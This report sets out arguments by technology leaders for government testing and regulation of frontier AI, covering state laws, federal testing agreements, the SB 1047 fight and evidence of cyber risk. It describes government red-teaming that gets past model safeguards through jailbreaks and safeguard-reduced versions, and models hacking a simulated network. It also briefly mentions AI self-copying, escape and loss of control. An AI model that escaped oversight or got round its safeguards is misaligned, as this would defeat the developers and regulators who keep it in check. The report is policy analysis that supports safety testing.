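# Technology leaders' arguments for government testing and regulation of advanced AI

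## What government testing of AI models means and what US rules exist

In government testing of an AI model, a public body examines the model, usually before release, to find out whether it could help someone do serious harm and whether its built-in protections work. Since 2023, the heads of several leading technology companies have asked governments to test the AI systems their own companies build, or to regulate them in some other way. Five of them proposed separate schemes in 2026: Dario Amodei of Anthropic, Sam Altman of OpenAI, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind, Elon Musk of xAI and Brad Smith of Microsoft. Much of their disagreement is about what a government should be allowed to do once it has a test result.

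The systems at issue are frontier models, the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. The think tank Center for American Progress, in *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* (2026), calls the term a "moving relative benchmark". It puts OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind clearly ahead in the United States. It also lists Meta, Nvidia, Microsoft and Chinese companies such as DeepSeek and Moonshot AI as building frontier models. A law needs a more precise definition, so legislators have set numerical thresholds. New York's law covers models trained with more than 10^26 arithmetic operations (a 1 followed by 26 zeros), according to IRMI's *The New York Responsible Artificial Intelligence Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*.

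### What a test involves

Testers begin by probing for dangerous abilities. They might see how far a model gets in finding a software flaw and writing code to exploit it. Developers train their commercial models to refuse such requests. A refusal would hide the ability, so companies often give government testers a version with its safeguards reduced or removed, according to *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*, an announcement by NIST, the US standards agency. The federal tests concentrate on cyberattacks, biological threats and chemical weapons, the newsletter article *U.S. to Evaluate Upcoming Models* reported in May 2026. These are all dangers of misuse, where a person does the harm with the model's help. The list does not include loss of control, where an AI system acts against its developer's intentions in ways the developer cannot readily stop.

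The testers then try to get past the safeguards on the version meant for customers. One common safeguard is a classifier, a smaller AI system that watches a conversation and blocks dangerous requests or answers. A technique for getting around safeguards is called a jailbreak. Jailbreaks can be narrow, unlocking one particular behaviour, or universal, unlocking a whole class of them. Anthropic's *Strengthening our safeguards through collaboration with US CAISI and UK AISI* describes how the company gave American and British government testers several early versions of its classifiers. The testers found vulnerabilities before and after release, and Anthropic used their findings to strengthen the system.

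A test that finds no serious flaw is weaker evidence of a model's safety than it may seem. Before Anthropic released its model Claude Fable 5 on June 9, 2026, the US government, Britain's AI Security Institute, private organisations and Anthropic's own staff spent thousands of hours attacking its safeguards. None of them found a universal jailbreak, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). Within three days of the release, the government had learned that researchers at Amazon could prompt the model into identifying software vulnerabilities. Anthropic replied that the technique was narrow and that weaker models already on sale could find the same flaws.

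The company had an obvious interest in reading the evidence that way. But it also pointed out that the industry and governments had no agreed measure of how bad a jailbreak must be before anyone should act on it, which was a problem whoever was right about Fable. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) proposed scoring each jailbreak on four criteria: how much ability an attacker gains beyond existing tools, how many different tasks the technique works for, how little effort it takes to turn into an attack, and how easily other people could find it. Without such a scale, people can disagree about whether a weakness found in testing matters.

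### How far a government can go

Governments can do more than test AI models. This table lists their options from the lightest involvement to the heaviest.

| Government involvement | How it works | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Published safety plans | Developers must publish their plans and report incidents; the state cannot stop a release | California's SB 53 |
| Voluntary testing | The government tests models that developers choose to submit | The US Commerce Department's agreements with five companies |
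| Compulsory testing | Developers must let the government test; a bad result does not in itself prevent release | The European Commission's power to evaluate general-purpose models |
| Power to block | The government can forbid or reverse a release, but developers need no permission beforehand | The US export controls that took Fable 5 offline in June 2026 |
| Licensing | Developers may not build or release certain models without permission | No US law for AI; the approval of new medicines works this way |

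An executive who "supports testing" may mean voluntary testing, compulsory testing or a government power to block a model's release. A company in a voluntary scheme can disregard the results or leave. Under compulsory testing, the company must let examiners in, but it can still release a model that fails and accept the bad publicity. Only a power to block lets the government keep a failed model off the market. A technology leader's endorsement of testing is therefore unclear unless the leader also says what should happen to a model that fails.

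People who propose AI rules often point to regulators in other fields. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) certifies that an aircraft design meets safety standards before airlines may fly it, and can ground aircraft that later prove unsafe. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) requires a manufacturer to show through clinical trials that a new drug is safe and effective before selling it. The Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), a private body funded by brokerage firms, writes and enforces rules for those firms under a federal agency's supervision. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) inspects nuclear material around the world to check that governments are not diverting it to weapons.

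### The state laws

Congress has passed none of the frontier AI bills before it, so the binding US rules written specifically for frontier models come from three states.

California Governor Gavin Newsom signed SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, on September 29, 2025, and it took effect on January 1, 2026. Goodwin's *California Moves to Regulate Frontier AI With a Focus on Catastrophic Risk* (2025) describes it as the country's first frontier AI safety legislation and as milder than a bill Newsom had vetoed a year earlier. According to Davis Wright Tremaine's *California Enacts AI Frontier Model Disclosure Law* (2025), every developer of a frontier model must publish a transparency report giving the model's release date, its intended uses and any restrictions on using it. Developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue must also publish a safety framework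 explaining how they assess and reduce catastrophic risks, and update it at least once a year. Developers have 15 days to report a critical safety incident to the state, and the law protects employee whistleblowers.

The California Legislature's *Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025) defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in damage. A model that helped criminals steal $900 million without hurting anyone would not meet this definition.

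New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act closely follows California's law. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the final version on March 27, 2026, and it takes effect on January 1, 2027, according to the legal alert *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026). Much as in California, all frontier developers must publish transparency reports, and those with more than $500 million in revenue must also publish and follow a safety framework, according to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations*. New York sets a stricter deadline for reporting incidents, at 72 hours. The act also creates an office in the state's Department of Financial Services that can write further rules, so the obligations may grow without another vote of the legislature.

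The penalties are small for companies of this size. According to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California*, the final amendment cut New York's maximum fines by 90%, to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one. California's cap is $1 million per violation. A $1 million fine is about 0.2% of annual revenue for the smallest company subject to the heavier duties, so publicity probably gives companies more reason to comply than the fines do.

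Under the California and New York laws, a company mostly describes its own safety work. The Illinois law, SB 315, also requires independent verification of key disclosures, as OpenAI's head of global affairs explained in Lehane (2026), *The US is advancing AI safety through state and federal action*. Governor JB Pritzker signed it in July 2026, and it takes effect at the start of 2027. Large developers must undergo annual independent audits from 2028, which no state had required before, according to another Morrison Foerster article, *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026). These audits still fall short of government testing, because the auditor reports on the company's conduct and the state does not examine the model itself.

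### Federal testing

The federal government tests AI models mainly by agreement with the companies. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) is part of the Commerce Department's National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). On May 5, 2026, it announced agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI that let it evaluate their models before release and keep studying them afterwards. It already had agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic, announced in August 2024 and since renegotiated to reflect the Trump administration's priorities, according to MeriTalk's *CAISI Enters Security Testing Agreements With Google, Microsoft, and xAI*.

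By May CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations, some of them on unreleased models. Specialists from other agencies take part through a task force called TRAINS. The agreements allow testing in classified settings but don't let CAISI block a release. NIST describes the aims as sharing information, "driving voluntary product improvements" and giving the government a clear understanding of what AI can do.

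A month later, on June 2, 2026, President Trump signed Executive Order 14409, which brought in the security agencies. The White House had favoured leaving the industry alone, but changed course after Anthropic announced in April that its Claude Mythos Preview model could exploit vulnerabilities in major operating systems. The order, published in the Federal Register as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), directs federal agencies to develop a classified set of tests for hacking ability. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA) decides which models are capable enough to count as "covered frontier models". Developers can ask the government whether a model qualifies. If it does, they can give the government early access and help choose the "trusted partners", such as operators of critical infrastructure, who will get the model before others.

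The signed order provides for early government access to a model "for a period of up to 30 days" before the developer plans to release it to "other trusted partners". Thirty days is the maximum, so a company that offered one week would comply. The period also ends when the trusted partners receive the model, which may be well before the public does. Center for AI Safety's *Anthropic Releases Fable, the US Government Restricts it* instead describes the order as asking for models 30 days before their general release. The Washington Times (2026) reported that an earlier draft, which the White House scrapped, would have invited companies to give the government 90 days.

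The order is also narrow because hacking ability alone decides whether a model is covered. A model that was poor at cyberattacks but could help someone make a pathogen would fall outside it. CAISI looks at biological and chemical dangers, but the order gives it no central role. The Treasury, the NSA and the government's civilian cybersecurity agency lead the work, and the Commerce Department is among those they consult.

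The order also states that nothing in the relevant section authorises a mandatory licensing or preclearance requirement. A commentary in Just Security, an online law journal, argued that the president could not have created one anyway without authority from an existing statute or a new law from Congress.

The details of the voluntary scheme are secret. Forlini (2026) reported in *‘Baffling’: White House won’t publicly release AI model evaluation framework* that several companies went to Washington on August 4 to review a draft, and that the White House planned to show it only to selected firms. The administration finalised the framework that month but still had not published it in mid-October. Conner (2026) wrote in *The Many Open Questions* that outsiders did not know, among other things, which models it covers. In September, Trump and six AI companies signed a separate voluntary accord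 on the companies' internal controls, audits and board oversight, according to Mascellino (2026) in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*.

### Voluntary on paper

Ten days after Trump signed the order, the government showed that it could take a model off the market without a licensing law. On June 12 it applied export controls to Fable 5 and to Mythos 5, a version with fewer safeguards that Anthropic had given to a small group of security partners. The controls barred foreign nationals, including Anthropic's foreign employees, from accessing either model. Anthropic could not reliably check users' nationality in real time, so it shut both models off for everyone. The government lifted the controls on Fable 5 on June 30, after Anthropic trained a new classifier to block the technique in the Amazon report, and the model became available again the next day.

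OpenAI had planned an open launch for its GPT-5.6 model, but at the government's request it released the model only to a small group of partners on June 26. The administration gave the go-ahead for a broad launch in July.

The Center for American Progress concludes that these steps add up to a licensing system that is voluntary "in name only", because every developer now knows what may happen if it refuses. It worries that a president could use such a system to favour friends and punish critics. *What Should Be Done* (2026), from the Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank with quite different politics, likewise describes a de facto "licensing/preapproval regime".

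"Licensing" slightly overstates the law, because no rule requires a company to ask permission before it releases a model. In June, the government used a blocking power from export law, with no published standard for when a model is too dangerous. But the distinction may matter little to a company deciding whether to go ahead with a launch that officials have asked it to delay.

The European Union has put comparable powers into law. Since August 2, 2026, its AI Act has let the European Commission evaluate general-purpose models, restrict their access to the European market and fine their providers up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, as The Next Web reported in *The EU can now inspect AI models* (2026). Providers do not need the Commission's approval to release a model.

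## The first calls for licensing and the fight over California's SB 1047

Technology leaders began by asking for the strictest kind of oversight. On May 16, 2023, less than six months after OpenAI released ChatGPT, Sam Altman told a Senate subcommittee that the government should consider licensing the most capable AI models. California's legislature later passed SB 1047, a bill milder in most respects than what Altman had requested, over OpenAI's opposition. Two years after his first testimony, Altman told a different Senate committee that requiring government approval before release would be disastrous.

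### Altman's request

Senator John Kennedy asked each witness at the 2023 hearing to propose two or three rules. Altman gave three, according to Hendrix's *Transcript* (2023). First, a new agency would license any AI work above a certain level of capability, and could revoke the licence. Second, models would have to pass specific safety tests before release, including one for whether a model could copy itself and escape onto outside computers. Third, independent experts would audit whether a model met the standards, so that nobody had to rely on the company or the agency alone.

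He told Senator Jon Ossoff that the easiest threshold for licensing would be the amount of computing used to build a model, which regulators could raise or lower as methods improved. He preferred a threshold based on what a model could do, though he admitted it would be harder to write. When asked for examples, he suggested a model that could manipulate people's behaviour or beliefs, or one that could help create new biological agents. Under his proposal, smaller companies, researchers and open-source projects would face lighter rules.

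Altman did not think that GPT-4, OpenAI's best model at the time, needed a licence. He told Senator Mazie Hirono that the scheme was for later systems, as the industry approached artificial general intelligence (AI that can do most intellectual work at least as well as people). He also rejected the six-month pause in training that thousands of people had called for in an open letter that spring. He thought audits and safety standards mattered more than a fixed delay.

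Altman was vaguer about the harm he had in mind. Senator Richard Blumenthal read out Altman's earlier statement that superhuman machine intelligence was probably the greatest threat to humanity's survival and asked whether he had been thinking of jobs, and Altman talked about jobs in reply. When another witness, the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus, pointed out that Altman still had not named his worst fear, Altman said that the industry might "cause significant harm to the world", and that this could happen in many ways. His clearest worry was about elections, where models might persuade voters one at a time with tailored disinformation.

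### How the senators answered

Senator Dick Durbin could not recall large companies ever coming to Congress to plead for regulation. Senator Lindsey Graham argued that because nobody can build a nuclear power plant without a licence, an agency should license AI tools too and be able to put a company out of business. Altman agreed with him. Christina Montgomery of IBM argued for regulating particular uses of AI, with the strictest rules for the riskiest uses. She wanted existing regulators to enforce the rules, rather than a new agency.

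Senator Josh Hawley doubted that an agency would work, because in his experience agencies "usually get captured by the interests that they're supposed to regulate". He proposed letting people harmed by AI sue the companies. Marcus replied that lawsuits can take a decade, which is too slow for many of the harms, though he wanted to keep them as one of several tools. He shared Hawley's worry about capture, and thought that rules so burdensome that only large companies could comply would shut out small competitors while doing little for safety.

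Blumenthal, a former state attorney general, warned that companies would "run circles around" an agency without enough money and scientific expertise. He had also heard many industries say that they favoured rules, "but not those rules", and then object to every rule anyone proposed, but he thought these witnesses were sincere.

### Every hand in the room

On September 13, 2023, Senate Majority Leader Chuck Schumer brought technology executives, critics and advocates to a closed forum on AI. Elon Musk, Bill Gates, Mark Zuckerberg, Google's Sundar Pichai and Altman attended. Schumer asked whether government should have a role in overseeing AI, and everyone raised a hand, as Jalonick and O'Brien reported in *Chuck Schumer says he asked Musk, Gates and others* (2023).

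Despite the show of hands, participants reached no clear consensus on how to regulate AI or which agency should do it, according to The Hill. Musk told reporters that the industry needed a "referee", and ETCentric's *Tech Titans Convene in Washington for First AI Insight Forum* (2023) reported that he called for a federal department of AI. IBM's chief executive, Arvind Krishna, opposed the licensing proposals that Microsoft and some other companies favoured. Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, had backed licensing that year.

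Hawley stayed away from the forum, calling it a "giant cocktail party for big tech". In May he had been one of the sharpest critics of a new agency, but by the time of the forum in September he and Blumenthal had introduced a bill under which a government body could audit certain AI systems before granting a licence. Congress did not pass the bill.

### The 2025 testimony

Altman returned to the Senate on May 8, 2025, for a Commerce Committee hearing on competition with China. The chairman, Ted Cruz, asked how harmful it would be if America followed Europe and created a "heavy-handed prior approval government regulatory process for AI". "I think that would be disastrous," Altman replied, according to Lima-Strong's *Transcript* (2025). Smith, also a witness, agreed that approval requirements would slow innovation.

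Cruz's question was loaded, and its comparison with Europe was wrong because the EU requires no such approval for general-purpose models. Altman was answering a question about government permission, and he did not reject safety tests by the companies themselves. When Senator Brian Schatz asked whether self-regulation was enough, Altman said no and added that "some policy is good".

Altman seems to have changed his mind by 2025. His two positions could be consistent, since he had wanted licences only for future systems much more capable than GPT-4 and Cruz asked about AI in general. But Altman did not draw that distinction when he answered Cruz, and the systems he had wanted to license were by then two years closer.

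People have offered several explanations for the change. Altman attributed it to experience, telling Schatz that "as I've learned more about how the world works, I'm more afraid" that policy could go too far. He cited no particular event or study, and he did not say that the dangers he had described in 2023 had turned out to be smaller. His answer gives little support to the idea that new evidence about risk changed his mind.

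Competition with China is a better supported explanation for Altman's change of position. He told Cruz that American models were the best in the world, but not by "a huge amount of time". He argued that rules on data or infrastructure could leave American companies with worse products, and that the rest of the world would then buy from someone else. Fortune (2025) contrasted this emphasis with the 2023 hearing, where lawmakers had been mainly concerned with safety. Altman had already raised the risk in 2023, when Senator Peter Welch asked him what could go wrong with a regulatory agency. The first danger he named was slowing American industry so much that China or another country moved ahead. He considered this a reason to design the agency carefully, but by 2025 he saw it as a reason not to require approval at all.

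Politics had also changed. Tech Brew's *Sam Altman changes his tune in the Senate* (2025) noted that Altman gave the new message "with another political party in power". President Trump had promised to remove barriers to AI, and Cruz opened the hearing by complaining that many in the industry had "foolishly" supported testing and government guidance. Altman then set aside his prepared remarks, saying that Cruz had inspired him. This was a poor moment to ask for a licensing agency, which makes Altman's choice of words easier to understand, though it doesn't prove that he shaped his views to suit the chairman.

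The change of government cannot be the whole explanation, because OpenAI came out against SB 1047 in August 2024, before Trump won the election. Commercial interest fits that timing better. By May 2025 ChatGPT had more than 500 million weekly users and OpenAI was part of a $500 billion infrastructure project, so a delayed release would have cost it far more than in 2023. But commercial interest could explain almost any position. A critic could say that OpenAI wanted licences in 2023 to keep out smaller rivals, although Altman had asked Congress to exempt them.

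On balance, the hearings suggest that Altman's stated reason was competition with China, and that a friendlier political setting was one reason he stated it so bluntly. Commercial interest is also a plausible motive, but it is hard to separate from the other two. His position changed again in 2026, when he asked for compulsory tests without a government power to block release. He also told Axios that OpenAI had "of course" submitted its Astra model for voluntary government review (*Altman raises stakes on government scrutiny as AI advances*, 2026).

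### What SB 1047 required

Senator Scott Wiener, a San Francisco Democrat, introduced SB 1047 in February 2024. It would have applied to a model only if training it took more than 10^26 arithmetic operations and cost more than $100 million, according to the final text in the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024). The bill would also have covered a company that adapted someone else's covered model, if the work cost more than $10 million and took at least 3 × 10^25 operations. Starting in 2027, a state agency could have changed the computing threshold, but only the legislature could have lowered the $100 million one.

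Before training a model, a developer had to put protections against theft in place and be able to shut the model down completely, including any training still under way. It also had to write a safety and security protocol setting out how it would test for dangerous abilities and when it would order a shutdown. The developer had to publish a redacted version, and the state attorney general could see the rest.

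Before releasing a model, the developer had to assess whether it could cause or materially enable a "critical harm". The bill defined this as mass casualties from a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, or mass casualties or at least $500 million in damage from a cyberattack on critical infrastructure. The definition also covered damage on that scale by a model acting with little human supervision, if the same conduct would be a serious crime for a person. This included some loss-of-control scenarios. Other harms of comparable severity counted too. The developer could not release a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm.

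SB 1047 would have required developers to hire an outside auditor every year from 2026, and to report safety incidents. It would also have barred them from punishing employees who told the authorities about violations, and let the attorney general sue companies that broke the rules.

SB 1047 would have let a company design its own tests, judge the results itself and go ahead without anyone's permission, so it was not a licensing system. But it would have given the state more power than a transparency law such as SB 53 does, because the attorney general could have asked a court to step in before any harm occurred. The table compares the bill with Altman's proposal to Congress.

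| | Altman's proposal, May 2023 | SB 1047 as passed, August 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Level of government | Federal, leading to international standards | California |
| Models covered | Those above a capability threshold, or a computing threshold if that proved easier | Those above both a computing and a cost threshold |
| Permission | A licence, which an agency could withdraw | None, but no release if the risk of critical harm was unreasonable |
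| Safety tests | The model must pass set tests before release | The developer designs and runs the tests |
| Outside audits | Yes | Yes, every year from 2026 |

### How Anthropic changed its position

The bill was originally stricter. An earlier version would have created a Frontier Model Division in the state's technology department to review annual certifications from developers, according to the California Senate Judiciary Committee. It would have required developers to give "reasonable assurance" that their models would not cause a catastrophe, with penalties for perjury if they lied in their filings.

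In a letter of July 23, 2024, signed by its state policy lead, Hank Dempsey, Anthropic (2024) said that it did not support SB 1047 as written but would if the legislature adopted all the company's amendments. Its main complaint was that the state could punish a company for having an inadequate safety plan even if nobody had been hurt. Anthropic thought it was too early for officials to know what an adequate plan looked like. Its own safety policy was less than a year old, and the company had found many ambiguities when it first applied the policy to a product.

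The company wanted deterrence instead. Developers would have to publish a safety plan and be honest about following it, but could decide what went into it. If a weakness in the plan contributed to a catastrophe, the developer would share the liability, even if a criminal had caused it. In the letter, Anthropic anticipated the objection that nobody blames a laptop manufacturer when a terrorist plans an attack on a laptop. It argued that the manufacturer can't prevent that, whereas a developer can train an AI system to refuse.

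Wiener substantially amended the bill on August 15, removing the Frontier Model Division and the perjury penalty, as Bustamante reported. The final text replaced the requirement that developers give "reasonable assurance" with one that they take "reasonable care", a familiar standard in negligence law. The amendments also narrowed the state's power to act before harm occurred.

Six days later Dario Amodei wrote to Governor Newsom that the new bill was "halfway between our suggested version and the original bill" and that its benefits now "likely outweigh its costs". The bill had changed since July, but Amodei's warning about the danger was much the same. Anthropic expected serious misuse of AI to become possible in as little as one to three years, and doubted that Congress would act in time.

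Even then, Amodei's support was lukewarm. He said Anthropic was not certain of its judgement, and he never directly asked Newsom to sign the bill. He still disliked the attorney general's power to seek court orders before any harm occurred, the duty on cloud companies to check their customers, and the short deadline for reporting incidents. But he expected stricter rules to make sense later. In perhaps two or three years, once companies knew which safety practices worked, the state might prescribe them, as it does in aerospace. He proposed regulating AI models like aircraft in 2026, within that period.

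### The other supporters and opponents

Musk backed the bill. He wrote on X on August 26, 2024, that it was a tough call but that California should probably pass it, since he had long wanted AI regulated like any other product that might endanger the public. His company, xAI, was building models large enough to fall under such rules. Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, whose research on neural networks underlies modern AI, also supported the bill. In an open letter that August with the computer scientist Stuart Russell and the legal scholar Lawrence Lessig, they called it the bare minimum for regulating the technology effectively.

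OpenAI argued that the federal government should regulate AI and that the bill would create legal uncertainty, while Meta said it would make California a worse place to develop AI, ThePrint reported. Google also wrote to Wiener with concerns. The venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz (2024) told him that the bill would not achieve its aims and would hinder investment and weaken America's lead. In a letter to Newsom, the U.S. Chamber of Commerce (2024) accepted an "important and appropriate role" for AI regulation but urged him to veto the bill, arguing that its requirements were premature and would duplicate federal work.

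Some opponents had no obvious commercial reason for objecting. House Science Committee Democrats (2024) acknowledged the August amendments but still saw substantial problems with how the bill was constructed. Fei-Fei Li, a Stanford computer scientist and AI company founder, argued in *Fortune* that the bill would hurt academic research and open-source development. Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, considered the existential danger that motivated the bill an illusion and feared the effect on open research. Andrew Ng, who co-founded the Google Brain research team, wanted the state to regulate applications of AI rather than the underlying technology. He compared the bill to holding the maker of an electric motor responsible when somebody uses the motor in a bomb.

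Ng and Anthropic draw opposite conclusions from nearly the same example, a motor in Ng's case and a laptop in Anthropic's. They disagree about how much control a developer has over what other people do with its model. If the model runs on the developer's own servers, the developer can train it to refuse harmful requests, watch for misuse and cut off an attacker, so Anthropic's argument is stronger. But anyone can download an open-weight model and strip out the refusals, and the developer can't take the model back, so Ng's comparison is much stronger for those models.

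The bill's treatment of open-weight models was a real point of dispute, although critics sometimes exaggerated it. The California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee pointed out in its analysis that the shutdown duty applied only to models the developer still controlled. Many had worried that developers would have to build a kill switch into every model. The harder problem was that developers had to consider the risks from modified copies of their models, including copies with the safeguards removed. A company planning to publish a very capable model's weights might have concluded that it could not meet this standard. Supporters could reply that some models are too dangerous to publish in a form that nobody can recall.

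The committee also noted that the required risk assessments broadly matched procedures that the developers "already claim to implement". OpenAI and Google DeepMind, for instance, had published their own safety frameworks. The bill would have turned voluntary plans into legal duties and let courts decide whether a plan was good enough. Anthropic's experience with its own policy gives some reason to be wary of doing that too soon. But legal duties also make promises enforceable, so a company's position on them is more informative than its general support for regulation.

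In September 2023, Altman, Zuckerberg, Pichai and Musk were at the meeting where everyone raised a hand in favour of regulating AI. Less than a year later, OpenAI opposed SB 1047, Meta and Google raised objections, and Musk supported it. An executive's support for regulation in general did not predict their company's position on the bill. The executives may still have been sincere, since a person can want AI rules and think a particular bill is bad. OpenAI's preference for federal rules was also reasonable, because a single national standard is easier to follow than fifty state ones. But in May 2025, Altman told senators, who could have written such a standard, that he was nervous about anyone setting standards too early.

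### Newsom's veto

SB 1047 passed the Assembly by 48 votes to 16 and the Senate by 30 votes to 9. Brice reported in *California's governor vetoes controversial AI safety bill* (2024) that the bill would have become the national standard in practice, because Congress had passed no comparable law, and that the industry lobbied hard against it. Newsom vetoed it on September 29, 2024.

In his veto message, Newsom (2024) objected mainly to using a model's size to decide whether to regulate it. He argued that smaller, specialised models might prove as dangerous as large ones, so the bill could give the public "a false sense of security". He also complained that the bill would apply strict standards to a large model's most basic functions, regardless of whether the model was used in a high-risk setting or with sensitive data. Both objections arise because cost and computing power are weak measures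 of danger, which is why Altman had preferred a capability threshold in 2023.

The objection about high-risk settings misses part of the bill's purpose. A model that can help someone make a biological weapon is dangerous even if no hospital or bank ever deploys it. Newsom's point about small models is better, but it supports widening the bill or improving its threshold more than it supports leaving the largest models without binding rules in the meantime.

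Newsom agreed with Wiener that California should not wait for a catastrophe, and he said the state might have to act alone if Congress did not act. He wanted rules based on evidence about what AI systems could actually do, and promised to work with the legislature on them.

A year later Newsom signed SB 53, also by Wiener. It again uses a computing threshold to decide which models to cover, so his complaint about size cannot explain why he vetoed one bill and signed the other. The bills differ more in what they demand of companies. One draft of SB 53 would have required developers to disclose whether they could shut a model down, but the Assembly committee stressed that this was "a disclosure requirement only" and did not oblige them to keep that ability. Anthropic endorsed SB 53 outright and contrasted its disclosure rules with the "prescriptive technical mandates" of SB 1047.

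## The dangers technology leaders cite and the evidence for them

In the two years after Newsom's veto of SB 1047, companies and outside testers gathered much more evidence about the dangers of AI. Most of the plans technology leaders proposed in 2026 name the same four dangers: cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control, and AI systems that speed up AI research.

Two of the leaders also said which dangers they expected first. Amodei wrote in *Policy on the AI Exponential* that the cyber risks were already here, that biological risks "may soon follow" and that serious risks from AI acting on its own "may not be far behind". Hassabis gave nearly the same order in *A Framework for Frontier AI and the Dawning of a New Age*, though he grouped nuclear risks with biological ones. Amodei worries about automated AI research mainly because it could bring on the other three dangers faster.

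### Cyberattacks

In August 2026 more than 100 companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft and Amazon Web Services, warned in an open letter that organisations had only months to prepare for AI-enabled cyberattacks, according to Axios' *OpenAI, Anthropic issue dire cyber threat warning* (2026). Some of the signatories sell AI tools for defending computer systems and stood to gain commercially from the warning, but the evidence for this danger is stronger than for any of the others.

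Much of that evidence began with Claude Mythos Preview. When Anthropic announced the model in April, it said Mythos had found thousands of flaws unknown to the software's developers, including some in every major operating system and web browser. Anthropic did not release the model to the public but gave it to about 50 organisations that maintain important software. By late May, Anthropic and these partners had found more than 10,000 flaws of high or critical severity, according to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026).

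Anthropic also ran Mythos on more than 1,000 open-source projects, where it flagged 6,202 flaws as high or critical in severity. Reviewers, nearly all from six independent security firms, examined 1,752 of those. They confirmed that 90.6% were real flaws but rated only 62.4%, or 1,094, as high or critical, so the model had rated many flaws too highly. Mozilla fixed 271 flaws in one version of its Firefox browser while testing Mythos, more than ten times as many as it had found in an earlier version with an older Claude model.

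Finding a flaw helps defenders only if somebody fixes it. Of the 530 serious open-source flaws that Anthropic had reported by May, developers had patched 75, partly because the usual 90-day period for fixing them had only just begun. But some of the volunteers who maintain the software asked Anthropic to slow down because they could not keep up. By November the backlog had grown. The security firm VulnCheck counted 217 flaws marked as fixed in Anthropic's public ledger and 4,866 more that Anthropic had reported to maintainers, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes* (2026).

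VulnCheck's data also gives the best reason to doubt that all these flaws will lead to a wave of attacks. Attackers exploit only about 1.4% of recorded flaws, and that share has barely changed, as Clubic reported in *Twice as many security flaws recorded in 2026 as in 2025* (2026). Most flaws are too hard to exploit or are in software that nobody wants to attack. But the number of recorded flaws more than doubled, to over 100,000 by mid-November. If 1.4% held in both years, attackers exploited about 1,400 of the flaws recorded in 2026, compared with fewer than 700 of those from 2025. The count also leaves out undetected attacks.

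#### The British network test

To test whether a model can carry out a whole attack, and not just find flaws, the UK AI Security Institute has it try to take over simulated computer networks called cyber ranges. Earlier in 2026, Mythos Preview became the first model to complete a range called The Last Ones, a 32-step attack on a small, weakly defended company network. The institute found that the model succeeded in three of ten attempts.

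The institute then built a much harder range, Zero Energy, with the security firm SpecterOps. It took five months. The designers followed many of the standard practices for defending a network and did not plant a way in, as they had in earlier ranges. The results came out on December 1, and Constantin (2026), in *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours*, reported these figures:

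| OpenAI model | Completed runs in which it took over the network | Median time | Median cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | None | – | – |
| GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 | 42.6 hours | $429 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 | 15.4 hours | $168 |

GPT-6.2 Astra's fastest run took 5 hours and 18 minutes and cost about $50. The models did some original security research, testing hypotheses and building their own tools. The institute had not seen this in its ranges before. Its chief executive, Henry de Zoete, wrote that the institute had expected the range to withstand the models for much longer.

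Several conditions favoured the models. OpenAI's safeguards against hacking were off, no security team was watching the network, and a setup error gave the models a head start. Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) concludes that the test does not show that a customer could have the public version break into a real company's network.

The three conditions do not matter equally. Turning off the safeguards cannot explain the result by itself, because GPT-5.6 Sol also ran without them and failed every time, according to the AI Security Institute's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026). The lack of defenders is a bigger problem. A real security team would have had 15 hours to notice a typical GPT-6.2 Astra intrusion, and the test does not show how often a team would have caught one.

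The institute thought its results supported OpenAI's decision to rate both Astra models "Critical" for hacking ability, the top level in the company's safety policy. Under that policy, a model is Critical if it can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-defended real systems without human help, or if it can plan and carry out new kinds of attack on such targets given only a general goal.

Tests on real software and hardware also found a sharp improvement, but with a clearer limit. The security firm Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* reports that the model solved 39% of the firm's "Hard" challenges, compared with 17% for GPT-5.6 Sol. Neither model solved any of the "Elite" challenges.

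#### The cryptography findings

On December 5, Anthropic and OpenAI announced that, while testing unreleased models, researchers at each company had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. In a joint statement (Anthropic, 2026), the companies said that the weaknesses lie in the underlying mathematics and have always existed. They had told the US government and were withholding their methods. They saw no immediate threat to the public, but both brought forward their own move to post-quantum cryptography, a newer kind of encryption based on different mathematics, to the first half of 2027.

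In *OpenAI, Anthropic say their nonpublic cryptography research presents no ‘immediate threat’*, Johnson (2026) took this to mean that no "cryptography apocalypse" was imminent. The US government was less consistent. The Rupture Brief's *Anthropic and OpenAI Say the Encryption Flaws Their Models Found Have Always* (2026) reports that on December 2 the National Security Agency called the discoveries "a significant threat" to systems protecting sensitive information, but in a notice issued with two other agencies that day, it found no immediate and widespread threat.

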